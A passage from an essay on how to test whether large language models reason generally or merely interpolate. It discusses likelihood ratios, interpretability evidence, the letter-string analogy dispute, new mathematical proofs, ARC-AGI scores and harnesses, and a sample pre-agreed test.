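5. They also know little about how auxiliary factors such as prompt format, tokenisation and the training distribution affect an LLM's scores.
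6. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, gives more direct access to a model's strategy.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that a well-designed test can identify which strategy a person uses, but premises 4 and 5 imply that an LLM's result on the same test is consistent with many strategies. Together with premise 6, this means that evidence from inside a model can distinguish between hypotheses that its behaviour can't.

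Premise 5 has a large effect on the numbers. If we know only that the strange format makes a rule-user fail between 5% and 80% of the time, a failure favours pattern matching by a factor of anywhere from 18 down to 1.1. Two careful people could pick different values in this range and disagree about whether the test showed anything.

Premise 4 affects the likelihood ratio, even though the prior odds between $R$ and $M$ are not part of it. "Matches stored patterns" covers many strategies, so the probability of 15 under $M$ is an average over them, weighted by how plausible we find each one. A random table answers 15 to 7 + 8 once in 19 times, whereas a matcher that continues the series 7 + 0, 7 + 1, 7 + 2 by going up one each time always answers 15. The ratio is 19 if $M$ contains only the random table, and 1 if it contains only the series-continuing matcher.

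The premises support the view that behaviour is currently weak evidence about LLMs, but they don't show that it has to stay weak. Testers can measure auxiliary factors and add controls, as comparative psychologists did with animals.

#### How direct is the access?

Premise 6 is the most doubtful. It works well in favourable cases, such as the small recurrent network in which Delétang and colleagues found one cluster of states for each situation in the parity task. For a larger model, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a three-stage mechanism in Llama3-70B, an open model from 2024. The task was to continue simple patterns such as ABA with arbitrary symbols. Some parts of the network turned the symbols into abstract variables, others predicted the next variable, and later ones retrieved the symbol it stood for. A model that only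 compared surface patterns would have no obvious use for such variables, so this is good evidence for a rule on this task.

However, Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a feature or circuit in a large network even when it contributes little to what the network does. An interpretability result therefore has a likelihood ratio too. Suppose a method reports a circuit for the rule in 90% of the models that use the rule and in 30% of those that don't. A reported circuit then multiplies the odds that a model uses the rule by only 3, less than an uncontrolled success did in the table above.

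To lower the 30%, researchers can switch the circuit off and see whether the answers change, but that is a behavioural test too. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* by Friedman and Duede (2026) argues that methods which map circuits and internal features onto everyday psychological categories are too fragile by themselves, and proposes combining them with severe behavioural tests in many contexts. Combining the two kinds of evidence seems better than ranking one above the other, because a circuit can explain why a model passed a test, while behavioural tests show whether the circuit affects the answers.

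Access is a more practical limit. Outsiders can examine the internals of Llama3-70B because its weights are public. For most of the strongest models of 2026, including the ones behind the year's best-known proofs, they have to rely on the models' behaviour or on what the developer reports.

### Letter strings in a strange alphabet

A long dispute about analogy problems shows how hard it can be to agree on what a failure means. In one such problem, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students problems like this with six types of change, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter or sorting. GPT-3 did better than the average student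 on most types without any training for the task, and Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on how often the ordinary alphabet appears in its training text. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) therefore used a made-up alphabet and larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all types of problem. The reasoning behind such tests comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023). A model should do about as well on an altered task as on the usual one if its procedure is general, and worse if its procedure only suits the usual conditions.

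Lewis and Mitchell made the test more systematic in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They created 28 alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and two more from symbols that aren't letters. They gave the problems, each with its alphabet written out, to 136 people and three OpenAI models. Across all alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became less familiar.

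Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came just after or just before a given one. GPT-4 answered at least 93% of these questions correctly in every group of alphabets. They concluded that the models lacked the generality of human analogy-making, and that GPT-3's earlier success might have come from similar sequences in its training data.

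#### The counting objection

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) attributed LLMs' errors on the altered problems to an auxiliary factor, poor counting. They argued that to solve these problems, a model must count to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. They tested this with one fully shuffled alphabet, using steps of one or two letters.

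GPT-4 alone got 21.7% right, while a version that could write and run code did about as well as people. When told not to run code, that version scored 22.5%, so running code made the difference, rather than some other feature of the system. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning also helped, but not enough to match people. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time for distances from −2 to 2, which is worse than guessing at random among those values.

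The 2024 preprint of this reply gives a more detailed breakdown, in which GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. It solved none of the 20 problems that required repairing a faulty sequence, but 16 of its 20 answers fitted a different rule that also explained the example. Sorting problems have the same ambiguity. If "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", the intended rule is to sort the letters by the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters explains the change equally well. A score that counts answers based on the second rule as errors partly measures whether the model uses the same rule as the testers, which isn't quite the same as measuring whether it can reason by analogy.

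#### Does the task require counting?

Lewis and Mitchell replied in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that solving these problems doesn't require knowing that b is the sixth letter of an alphabet. They said it is enough to understand what "next" means in the alphabet provided, and that the models had shown this understanding. Millière and Rathkopf, who side with Webb and colleagues, say that even someone who never numbers the letters must keep track of how many steps to take, which is trivial for a person looking at the list but hard for an LLM.

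The two control tests conflict less than they seem to. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 for the next letter, which tests whether it can apply a step. Webb and colleagues asked for the distance between two letters, which tests whether it can recognise a step but also requires a number. An analogy with a step of one requires GPT-4 to recognise the step in the example and then apply it, without giving a number. Asking "does this letter come just after that one?" would have tested recognition without requiring a number. The two teams also used different versions of GPT-4 and differently shuffled alphabets.

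The success with code is ambiguous as well. If GPT-4 can reason by analogy but can't count, code should help, and it did. But the code also turned strange letters into ordinary number sequences, such as "5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9; 21 22 23 24 → ?". A model that matches patterns could have seen many sequences like that in training, so code could help it too. Webb and colleagues accept that the code made the problems more familiar, but they argue that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so without being told to. That is a fair point about GPT-4 with its tools, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 alone had a general procedure.

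Lewis and Mitchell's second paper has better evidence for their position, because difficulty with counting letters can't explain the result. They used grids of digits in which the solver must fill in a missing entry, a task on which Webb and colleagues had found that GPT-3 did better than people.

| Accuracy on digit grids | Usual version | Gap in a random place | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
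| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions, yet it did much worse when the gap wasn't at the end. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, though, which is what we would expect from a general procedure. Someone could still propose another auxiliary factor, such as the difficulty a model trained to continue text might have with filling a gap in the middle, but they would have to test it, as Webb and colleagues tested counting.

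Given the counting experiments, GPT-4's failures on letter strings are weak evidence that it couldn't reason by analogy. The experiments don't refute the narrower claim that its performance was less robust than people's.

#### The same test in November 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave 1,200 problems from the benchmark of Webb and colleagues to five newer models:

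| | Step of one letter | Step of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5% on the problems with a step of two. The failures of 2023 and 2024 therefore did not reflect a permanent limit of language models. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the problems with a step of one when it used low reasoning effort, so the amount of computation also affects the result.

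It is less clear whether the scores reflect rules or stored patterns. The benchmark uses a single shuffled alphabet, and its problems have been online since 2023, so a model might have learned that alphabet in training. Webb and colleagues had the same worry about GPT-4, so they retested the version that could run code on a new alphabet and found almost the same accuracy. Long and colleagues didn't try a new alphabet or report whether the models could run code. Both omissions would be easy to fix. There are about $4\times10^{26}$ ways to order 26 letters, so a freshly shuffled alphabet would almost certainly be new to any model. A score of 97% on such an alphabet, without code, would be much harder to explain by stored patterns.

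### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because their answers can't be in the training data unless someone solved them unnoticed. One example is a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points in a row, each one unit from the next, give 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid gives 180. Large grids with carefully chosen spacing do somewhat better, and Erdős conjectured that nothing could do much better than those. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

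These results are strong evidence against the claim that models can only repeat or reword solutions from their training text. Suppose there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone had already published a disproof that everyone else overlooked. Suppose also that a person who thinks models can find new proofs would have given this one only a 1 in 100 chance. The disproof still favours that person's view by 100 to 1. A result can be strong evidence for a view even if it was improbable under that view, as long as it was much less probable under the rival view.

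The unit distance result is also evidence against the idea that models repeat the prevailing opinion. Erdős's conjecture presumably appeared many times in the training text, and a model that repeated that opinion would have tried to prove the conjecture or declined to answer.

The year's results don't weaken other versions of "models only interpolate". One version is that a model needs an expert to steer it. The Riemann proof doesn't test this, because Alpöge guided Claude, and a human guide is an auxiliary factor that can raise a score. The results also don't weaken Marcus's doubt about fields without strict checking. He and someone who expects models to do well everywhere would both predict success in mathematics, so the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1 however many more theorems models prove. Only results from a field without proof checkers could favour one view over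 the other.

A more modest claim is that models usually fail on unfamiliar problems, which is close to what Howard's curve-fitting picture implies. A list of successes can't refute this claim, because the failure rate also depends on how many attempts failed. To test it, we would need the results of every attempt on a set of problems chosen beforehand.

The alternative claim, that models succeed only close to known solutions, would rule out models finding some proofs if it specified a measure of distance and a maximum distance. Nobody had specified either before these results, so people can describe October's weaker result on the zeta function, which came before the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, as close to known methods or far beyond them.

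In the version where everything a model produces is a recombination of what it has seen, the claim rules out no test result. Every proof combines known definitions and rules of inference, and in Lean each step applies a fixed rule to earlier statements. The claim is therefore true of the Riemann proof, any other proof a model might have found, and every proof by a human mathematician. It would also have been consistent with the models finding no proofs in 2026. Because the claim and its denial give every outcome the same probability, no result can count for or against it.

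The claim becomes testable if its supporters specify something models cannot do. For example, they could predict that models can combine published methods but will never introduce an intermediate concept that is missing from the literature and that mathematicians then use in other proofs. A single such concept from a model would refute that prediction.

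## Agreeing on a test before the result is known

A prediction like this is most useful if both sides accept the test before anyone knows the result. Researchers have two established ways to arrange this. With preregistration, they publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data, so everyone can see if they later change the analysis to suit the results. In an adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, people with rival theories state their predictions in advance and design the study together, which makes it harder for either side to call the test unfair afterwards.

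### Two theories of consciousness

One large adversarial collaboration compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex plays a central part in this. Supporters of integrated information theory place consciousness mainly at the back of the brain, where they think neural connections integrate information best.

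Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers in a group called the Cogitate Consortium, which preregistered the predictions and published its results in *Nature* in 2025. The group showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each and recorded their brain activity with three methods. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the picture was visible.

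Both theories were partly right. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown, and activity in the prefrontal cortex carried information about what people were seeing. But the predicted lasting synchrony didn't appear, and the predicted burst at the end was mostly absent.

Neither side gave up its theory, and both pointed to limits of the experiment. In September 2023, after the first results had attracted press coverage, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The dispute continued even though each side had a prediction fail in a test it had accepted as fair, so agreeing on predictions evidently doesn't commit anyone to concede when one fails.

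A bet worked better in that respect. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Because the bet had a deadline, an unclear result counted as a win for Chalmers. Koch conceded in June 2023 and gave Chalmers a case of wine.

### What would a definitive test be?

Egg Syntax, an AI safety researcher, tried to find a similar test for language models. In the June 2024 post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, Egg Syntax defined general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, in novel situations. If LLMs lack this ability and more scale won't provide it, AI that can do research by itself is probably further away than many forecasters expect.

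The post's main evidence that LLMs lacked it was that they did badly on three kinds of task: the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, planning trips and meetings, and Blocksworld, where the solver rearranges a stack of blocks. A commenter soon discredited the planning evidence by finding errors in the benchmark. One problem asked for stays of 5, 4 and 7 days within a 14-day trip, which works only if a travel day counts for two cities. LLMs failed almost completely on Blocksworld when researchers disguised the problem by replacing its ordinary words. But the replacements included phrases such as one object "feasting" another, and Egg Syntax suspected that such odd English made the problems harder for reasons unrelated to planning.

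In the comments on the post, a sceptic argued that current AI is good at interpolation and terrible at extrapolation. Egg Syntax replied that nobody has a good way to tell the two apart for a model trained on much of the internet, and asked what a minimal definitive test would be. The sceptic didn't know, but suggested training a model only on numbers and addition, explaining multiplication in terms of addition, then division in terms of multiplication, and seeing how far it could go. Since nobody is going to train a leading LLM without multiplication, Egg Syntax asked whether invented operations would do instead. The sceptic found arbitrary operations less convincing, unless each one built on the last as multiplication builds on addition.

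The commenter was also reluctant to say beforehand what evidence would be convincing, because people had once wrongly thought that chess would prove intelligence. That worry is reasonable, but not naming the evidence in advance gives the other side no way to win the argument.

The two compared predictions for an experiment that Egg Syntax was planning, and both expected current models to solve easy cases and fail on hard ones. They disagreed about whether larger models would get much further, so a single round of results couldn't have favoured either view. They would have had to predict how quickly the difficulty of the hardest solvable case would rise with model size, and test models of several sizes.

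#### The update after o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested it on Blocksworld in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. Egg Syntax reported in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* that the best score on the ordinary version rose from 57.6% to 97.8%. On the disguised version, o1-preview scored 52.8%, while earlier models had scored at most 4.3%. Egg Syntax went from 65% to 80% confident that the current architecture, with tools, would go on to do original AI research.

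Valmeekam and colleagues had long been sceptical that LLMs could plan. They classed o1-preview as a "Large Reasoning Model", or LRM, so their title could still state that LLMs can't plan. Egg Syntax complained that this moved the goalposts. The new name is defensible, because o1-preview had extra training and used far more computation per question. But it still produced text one token at a time, and the original claim hadn't specified whether such a model would count as an LLM. A definition of "LLM" written in 2023 could have prevented this argument.

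### Invented systems with hidden rules

Egg Syntax then ran a preregistered pilot experiment, written up with Nicky Case in January 2025 as *Numberwang*. The experiment used 10 hidden rules about lists of whole numbers, such as "the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers". Each of 11 LLMs saw three lists that obeyed a rule. It could then propose five lists at a time and learn which of them obeyed, for up to 19 rounds, before stating the rule.

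The models found 11% of the rules on average. Four of them found none, five found one, o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. Many failed because they proposed only lists that fitted their current guess. One rule was that the number of items must be prime. After four rounds, o1-preview concluded that any list of two or more whole numbers fitted the rule. It had not proposed any list longer than three items, and a list of four would have refuted its guess.

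Readers raised several auxiliary factors. One predicted that Sonnet would find at least 70% of the full set of 60 rules if it could write each guess as a Python function and check it against all the earlier lists. Egg Syntax gave this a 30% chance. Others asked for a proper human baseline. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, which inspired the pilot, only about a fifth of people found the single rule, though Wason had deliberately given them a misleading example. In about a quarter of cases, mostly with smaller models, an LLM failed because its answers weren't in the required format.

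Some of the 10 rules were probably in the training data, so the main experiment used invented worlds. A program would generate objects with made-up names, properties and operations, and hidden laws connecting them. A world might contain eight "zorples", and "splorficating" a zorple might double its "zibblosity". The LLM would choose experiments, an automated assistant would report what happened, and the LLM would then have to predict new outcomes or write down the laws.

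Before running this test, Egg Syntax asked readers to predict the outcome, to say whether a surprise would change their minds and, if it wouldn't, to suggest how to strengthen the test. One reader, who placed LLMs 70% of the way from parrot to general reasoner, predicted that most current models would find the equivalent of Newton's laws if they could observe forces and accelerations directly, but that perhaps only OpenAI's o3 would do so from distances and times alone.

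In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, Egg Syntax reports that LLMs can do scientific research in toy novel domains, but unreliably. Egg Syntax now considers the question answered and sees no fundamental limit in the architecture. The detailed results were still unpublished in August 2026, so sceptics had no scores to compare with their predictions. The summary also roughly matches what both Egg Syntax and the sceptical commenter had expected.

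Calling these worlds "clearly out-of-distribution", as Egg Syntax did, is also a problem because the names are new but a law that doubles a number is very familiar. Someone who counts recombination as interpolation could accept a perfect score without changing their mind, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand that familiar arithmetic under new names is new enough.

### ARC-AGI as a public criterion

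François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, started from a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined the generalisation difficulty of a task using Kolmogorov complexity. Let $t$ be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training data, and $s$ the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The difficulty is

$$\frac{K(s\mid t)}{K(s)}$$

where $K(s\mid t)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when given $t$. The result is close to 0 if the training solution already solves the test, and close to 1 if it is no help.

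Suppose plain addition takes 20 bits to write and a cap at 13 adds 10 more. Plain addition is then the shortest program for the 75 training pairs. If the test also uses plain addition, $t$ and $s$ are the same and the difficulty is about 0, even though a look-up table would fail on all 25 held-out pairs. If the true rule has the cap, the difficulty is about 10/30, or a third. So the definition measures how misleading the simplest solution is, which may differ a lot from how hard the test is for a particular network.

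Chollet also wanted to account for what a system's developers knew. A chess program can handle positions it has never encountered because its programmers anticipated them, and he didn't want to credit the program for that. Nobody can calculate his measure for an LLM, since Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable and the training data are mostly private. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. Its puzzles require little knowledge, and people can solve them, but developers haven't seen them.

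In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop made the puzzles a public contest, offering $500,000 for a system that solved 85% of them. That December, o3 scored 75.7% within the limit on computation and 87.5% when allowed far more. Chollet called this an important advance in adapting to new tasks, but noted that o3 still failed on some very easy puzzles. He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

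This criterion explains why new versions of ARC-AGI keep appearing. Chollet announced the rule for changing the test, though people can still fairly complain that it changes. The criterion is a strange way to settle a dispute, because a model can fail it at any time but can never conclusively pass.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, lasted about a year and a half. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and the best score on the hidden puzzles was 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's system won the 2026 contest with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. These programs run offline, so they can't use a commercial LLM during the test. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

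### Which set-up counts?

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of simple video games without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number that people needed when they first played. An agent scores 100% only if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

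ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the contest, states that a hidden set of games makes memorisation impossible. That is true of those particular games, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar ones, which is the kind of preparation Chollet wanted to take into account.

Scores rose very quickly, and by very different amounts depending on the software harness around the model:

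| Month in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's own harness | Harness adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 80% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The argument over harnesses began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. They let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and they compressed long histories to fit into its input. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

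ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the adapted one preserves its reasoning between moves. With the adapted harness, Astra scored 98.4% at medium reasoning effort and 98.6% at maximum. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum. Extra effort may have helped more with the standard harness because a model that loses its reasoning has to work much of it out again before each move.

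Both the model and the harness made a large difference to Astra's score. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits only the harness, but the table doesn't support this. The best score on ARC Prize's own harness rose from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September, and better memory can't explain that rise unless the harness changed. When GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning, its score only tripled and was still far below Astra's.

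The adapted harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning between moves. For comparing companies, a standard harness has the advantage of testing all models the same way. The choice also affects the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but ranks below it in the ARC Prize results table, which lists the higher scores.

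Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to its weights. However, when a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. They also gave the model a strategy for discovering rules, so some of the credit belongs to them. That help matters under Chollet's definition, whereas a harness that only keeps the model's own reasoning adds no knowledge from the developers.

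The adapted scores would have refuted a claim made in March that LLMs can't learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and according to ARC Prize it did so by turning the games into compact logical rules. A sceptic could still claim that LLMs can't do this without any memory of their reasoning, but only if they had specified that condition in March.

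### Fresh problems and rated demands

Competitions are another way to agree on a test in advance. The International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, gives all contestants the same six new problems at the same time. The organisers set the rules beforehand, the problems can't have been in a system's training data unless they leaked, and the contestants' scores provide a human baseline.

A competition guarantees that its problems are new but doesn't measure how new they are, so they may still be very similar to old ones. Repeated attempts can also weaken the guarantee. In this year's ARC Prize contests, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries, an average of nearly 12 per team. Entrants who see a score after each attempt can gradually tune their systems to the hidden puzzles, so the final ranking should use puzzles on which entrants have not received scores.

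In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge it demands. One scale measures how unusual the question is. They use a model's results on rated questions to estimate how its success rate falls as each demand rises, and then predict whether it will succeed on a question it hasn't attempted.

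They tested this with 15 LLMs and 63 tasks. On new tasks and benchmarks, the demand ratings predicted success better than methods based on embeddings or a fine-tuned language model. This comes closer than ARC-AGI to the kind of vocabulary the dispute needs, because the ratings classify a question without using the score and predict which questions a model will fail.

It has two weaknesses as a way to settle the dispute. An LLM did the rating, so both sides would have to trust its judgement of what is unusual. A model could also match the predictions perfectly whether it used general rules or stored patterns, since the method extrapolates from past scores without assuming either. The two proposals would work well together. Someone could rate a competition's problems after the model's weights are fixed, and both sides could publish a probability of success for each problem before the contest.

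### Abilities that resist a specific test

Some sceptics will object that no test agreed in advance can capture what they mean by general ability. They might argue that general ability is the ability to deal with things nobody thought of, and that developers can train for any test once it is written down. Chess is the usual example. The sceptical commenter similarly said that no single test is safe once people have started making training data for it.

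This is a good argument against a fixed list of questions, but two people can instead agree on a procedure for choosing tasks. For example, after the developer has finished training, an independent person could invent tasks that most people can solve. A sceptic who expects models to fail on unforeseen tasks should be willing to predict a low score on these.

It is harder to test whether a model notices that there is something to investigate, because describing the task gives part of the answer away. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put LLMs in simulated worlds where one or more physical laws had changed (heavier objects might fall more slowly, for example) and gave them no research task or hint. GPT-6 Astra had a discovery rate of 16.7%, and the other 11 models scored zero. GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where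 it also had to work out the rules but knew it was playing a game. In another benchmark, *CausalGame* (2026), agents plan their own experiments in games with hidden causes and misleading data, and none of the agents tested reasoned reliably about causes.

People can test even a vague ability such as noticing the unexpected, though someone can always name a part of it that the test left out. Faisal reports that the next version, ARC-AGI-4, will aim to test the ability to invent new ideas. If a sceptic rejects every such test in advance and proposes no other, the two sides cannot settle their disagreement by experiment.

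### An agreement about adding digits

Suppose Ann thinks that a small network trained on the 75 pairs will learn to add, while Ben thinks it will only learn the sums it has seen. Before anyone trains a network, they sign this:

| Term | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Outside the training distribution" means the 25 pairs whose training probability is zero |
| Input coding | One-hot, so the network isn't told that 7 is close to 8 |
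| Answer | One number, rounded to the nearest whole number |
| Novelty | 10 "near" pairs with sums up to 13, and 15 "far" pairs with sums from 14 to 18, which never occur as training answers |
| Tools | No calculator and no written working |
| Baselines | A random table gets 1 in 19 right; addition with a cap at 13 gets all the near pairs and none of the far ones |
| Runs | 20 networks with different random starting weights, counting every network that gets all 75 training pairs right |

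Each line prevents an argument later. If the network had to choose among 19 labels instead of giving a number, it would have no reason to choose the labels 14 to 18, and Ann could blame the format for its wrong answers. Rounding matters because a kernel model with the right kind of rule can still give 14.0 for 7 + 8, as the earlier calculation showed. If Ann thinks that is close enough, she has to ask for a wider margin now. Ben could point out that with a margin of 1.5, the capped rule would get 5 of the 15 far pairs right, so they would need a higher pass mark.

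They also add a control. Someone trains the same kind of network on all 100 pairs, and if it can't fit them, the test is void. Otherwise Ann could blame a failure on the network being too small.

Ann predicts at least 80% on both groups of pairs, and Ben predicts at most 10% on both. If the networks were random tables, their average on the far pairs would exceed 10% less than once in a thousand tests. The concessions are part of the agreement:

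| Average score | Ann concedes | Ben concedes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% on both groups | Nothing | Ordinary training can extend a simple rule to questions of probability zero |
| At most 10% on both groups | This kind of network doesn't learn to add from these 75 pairs | Nothing |
| At least 80% on near pairs, at most 10% on far pairs | The networks haven't learned to add | The networks can answer some questions they have never seen |
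| Anything else | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row is a draw, and they agree to publish it as a draw. They also write down that no result will count as evidence about 12 + 7, a third addend or LLMs.

They would need a different task to settle the same dispute about a commercial LLM, because every LLM's training data includes addition. They could give ten invented symbols secret values from 0 to 9, define an operation that adds those values, and put the 75 training examples in the prompt. They would choose the values after the model's release and decide whether the model may write out its reasoning or run code. If Ben still considers this disguised addition, and therefore familiar, they should choose a different operation before testing the model.
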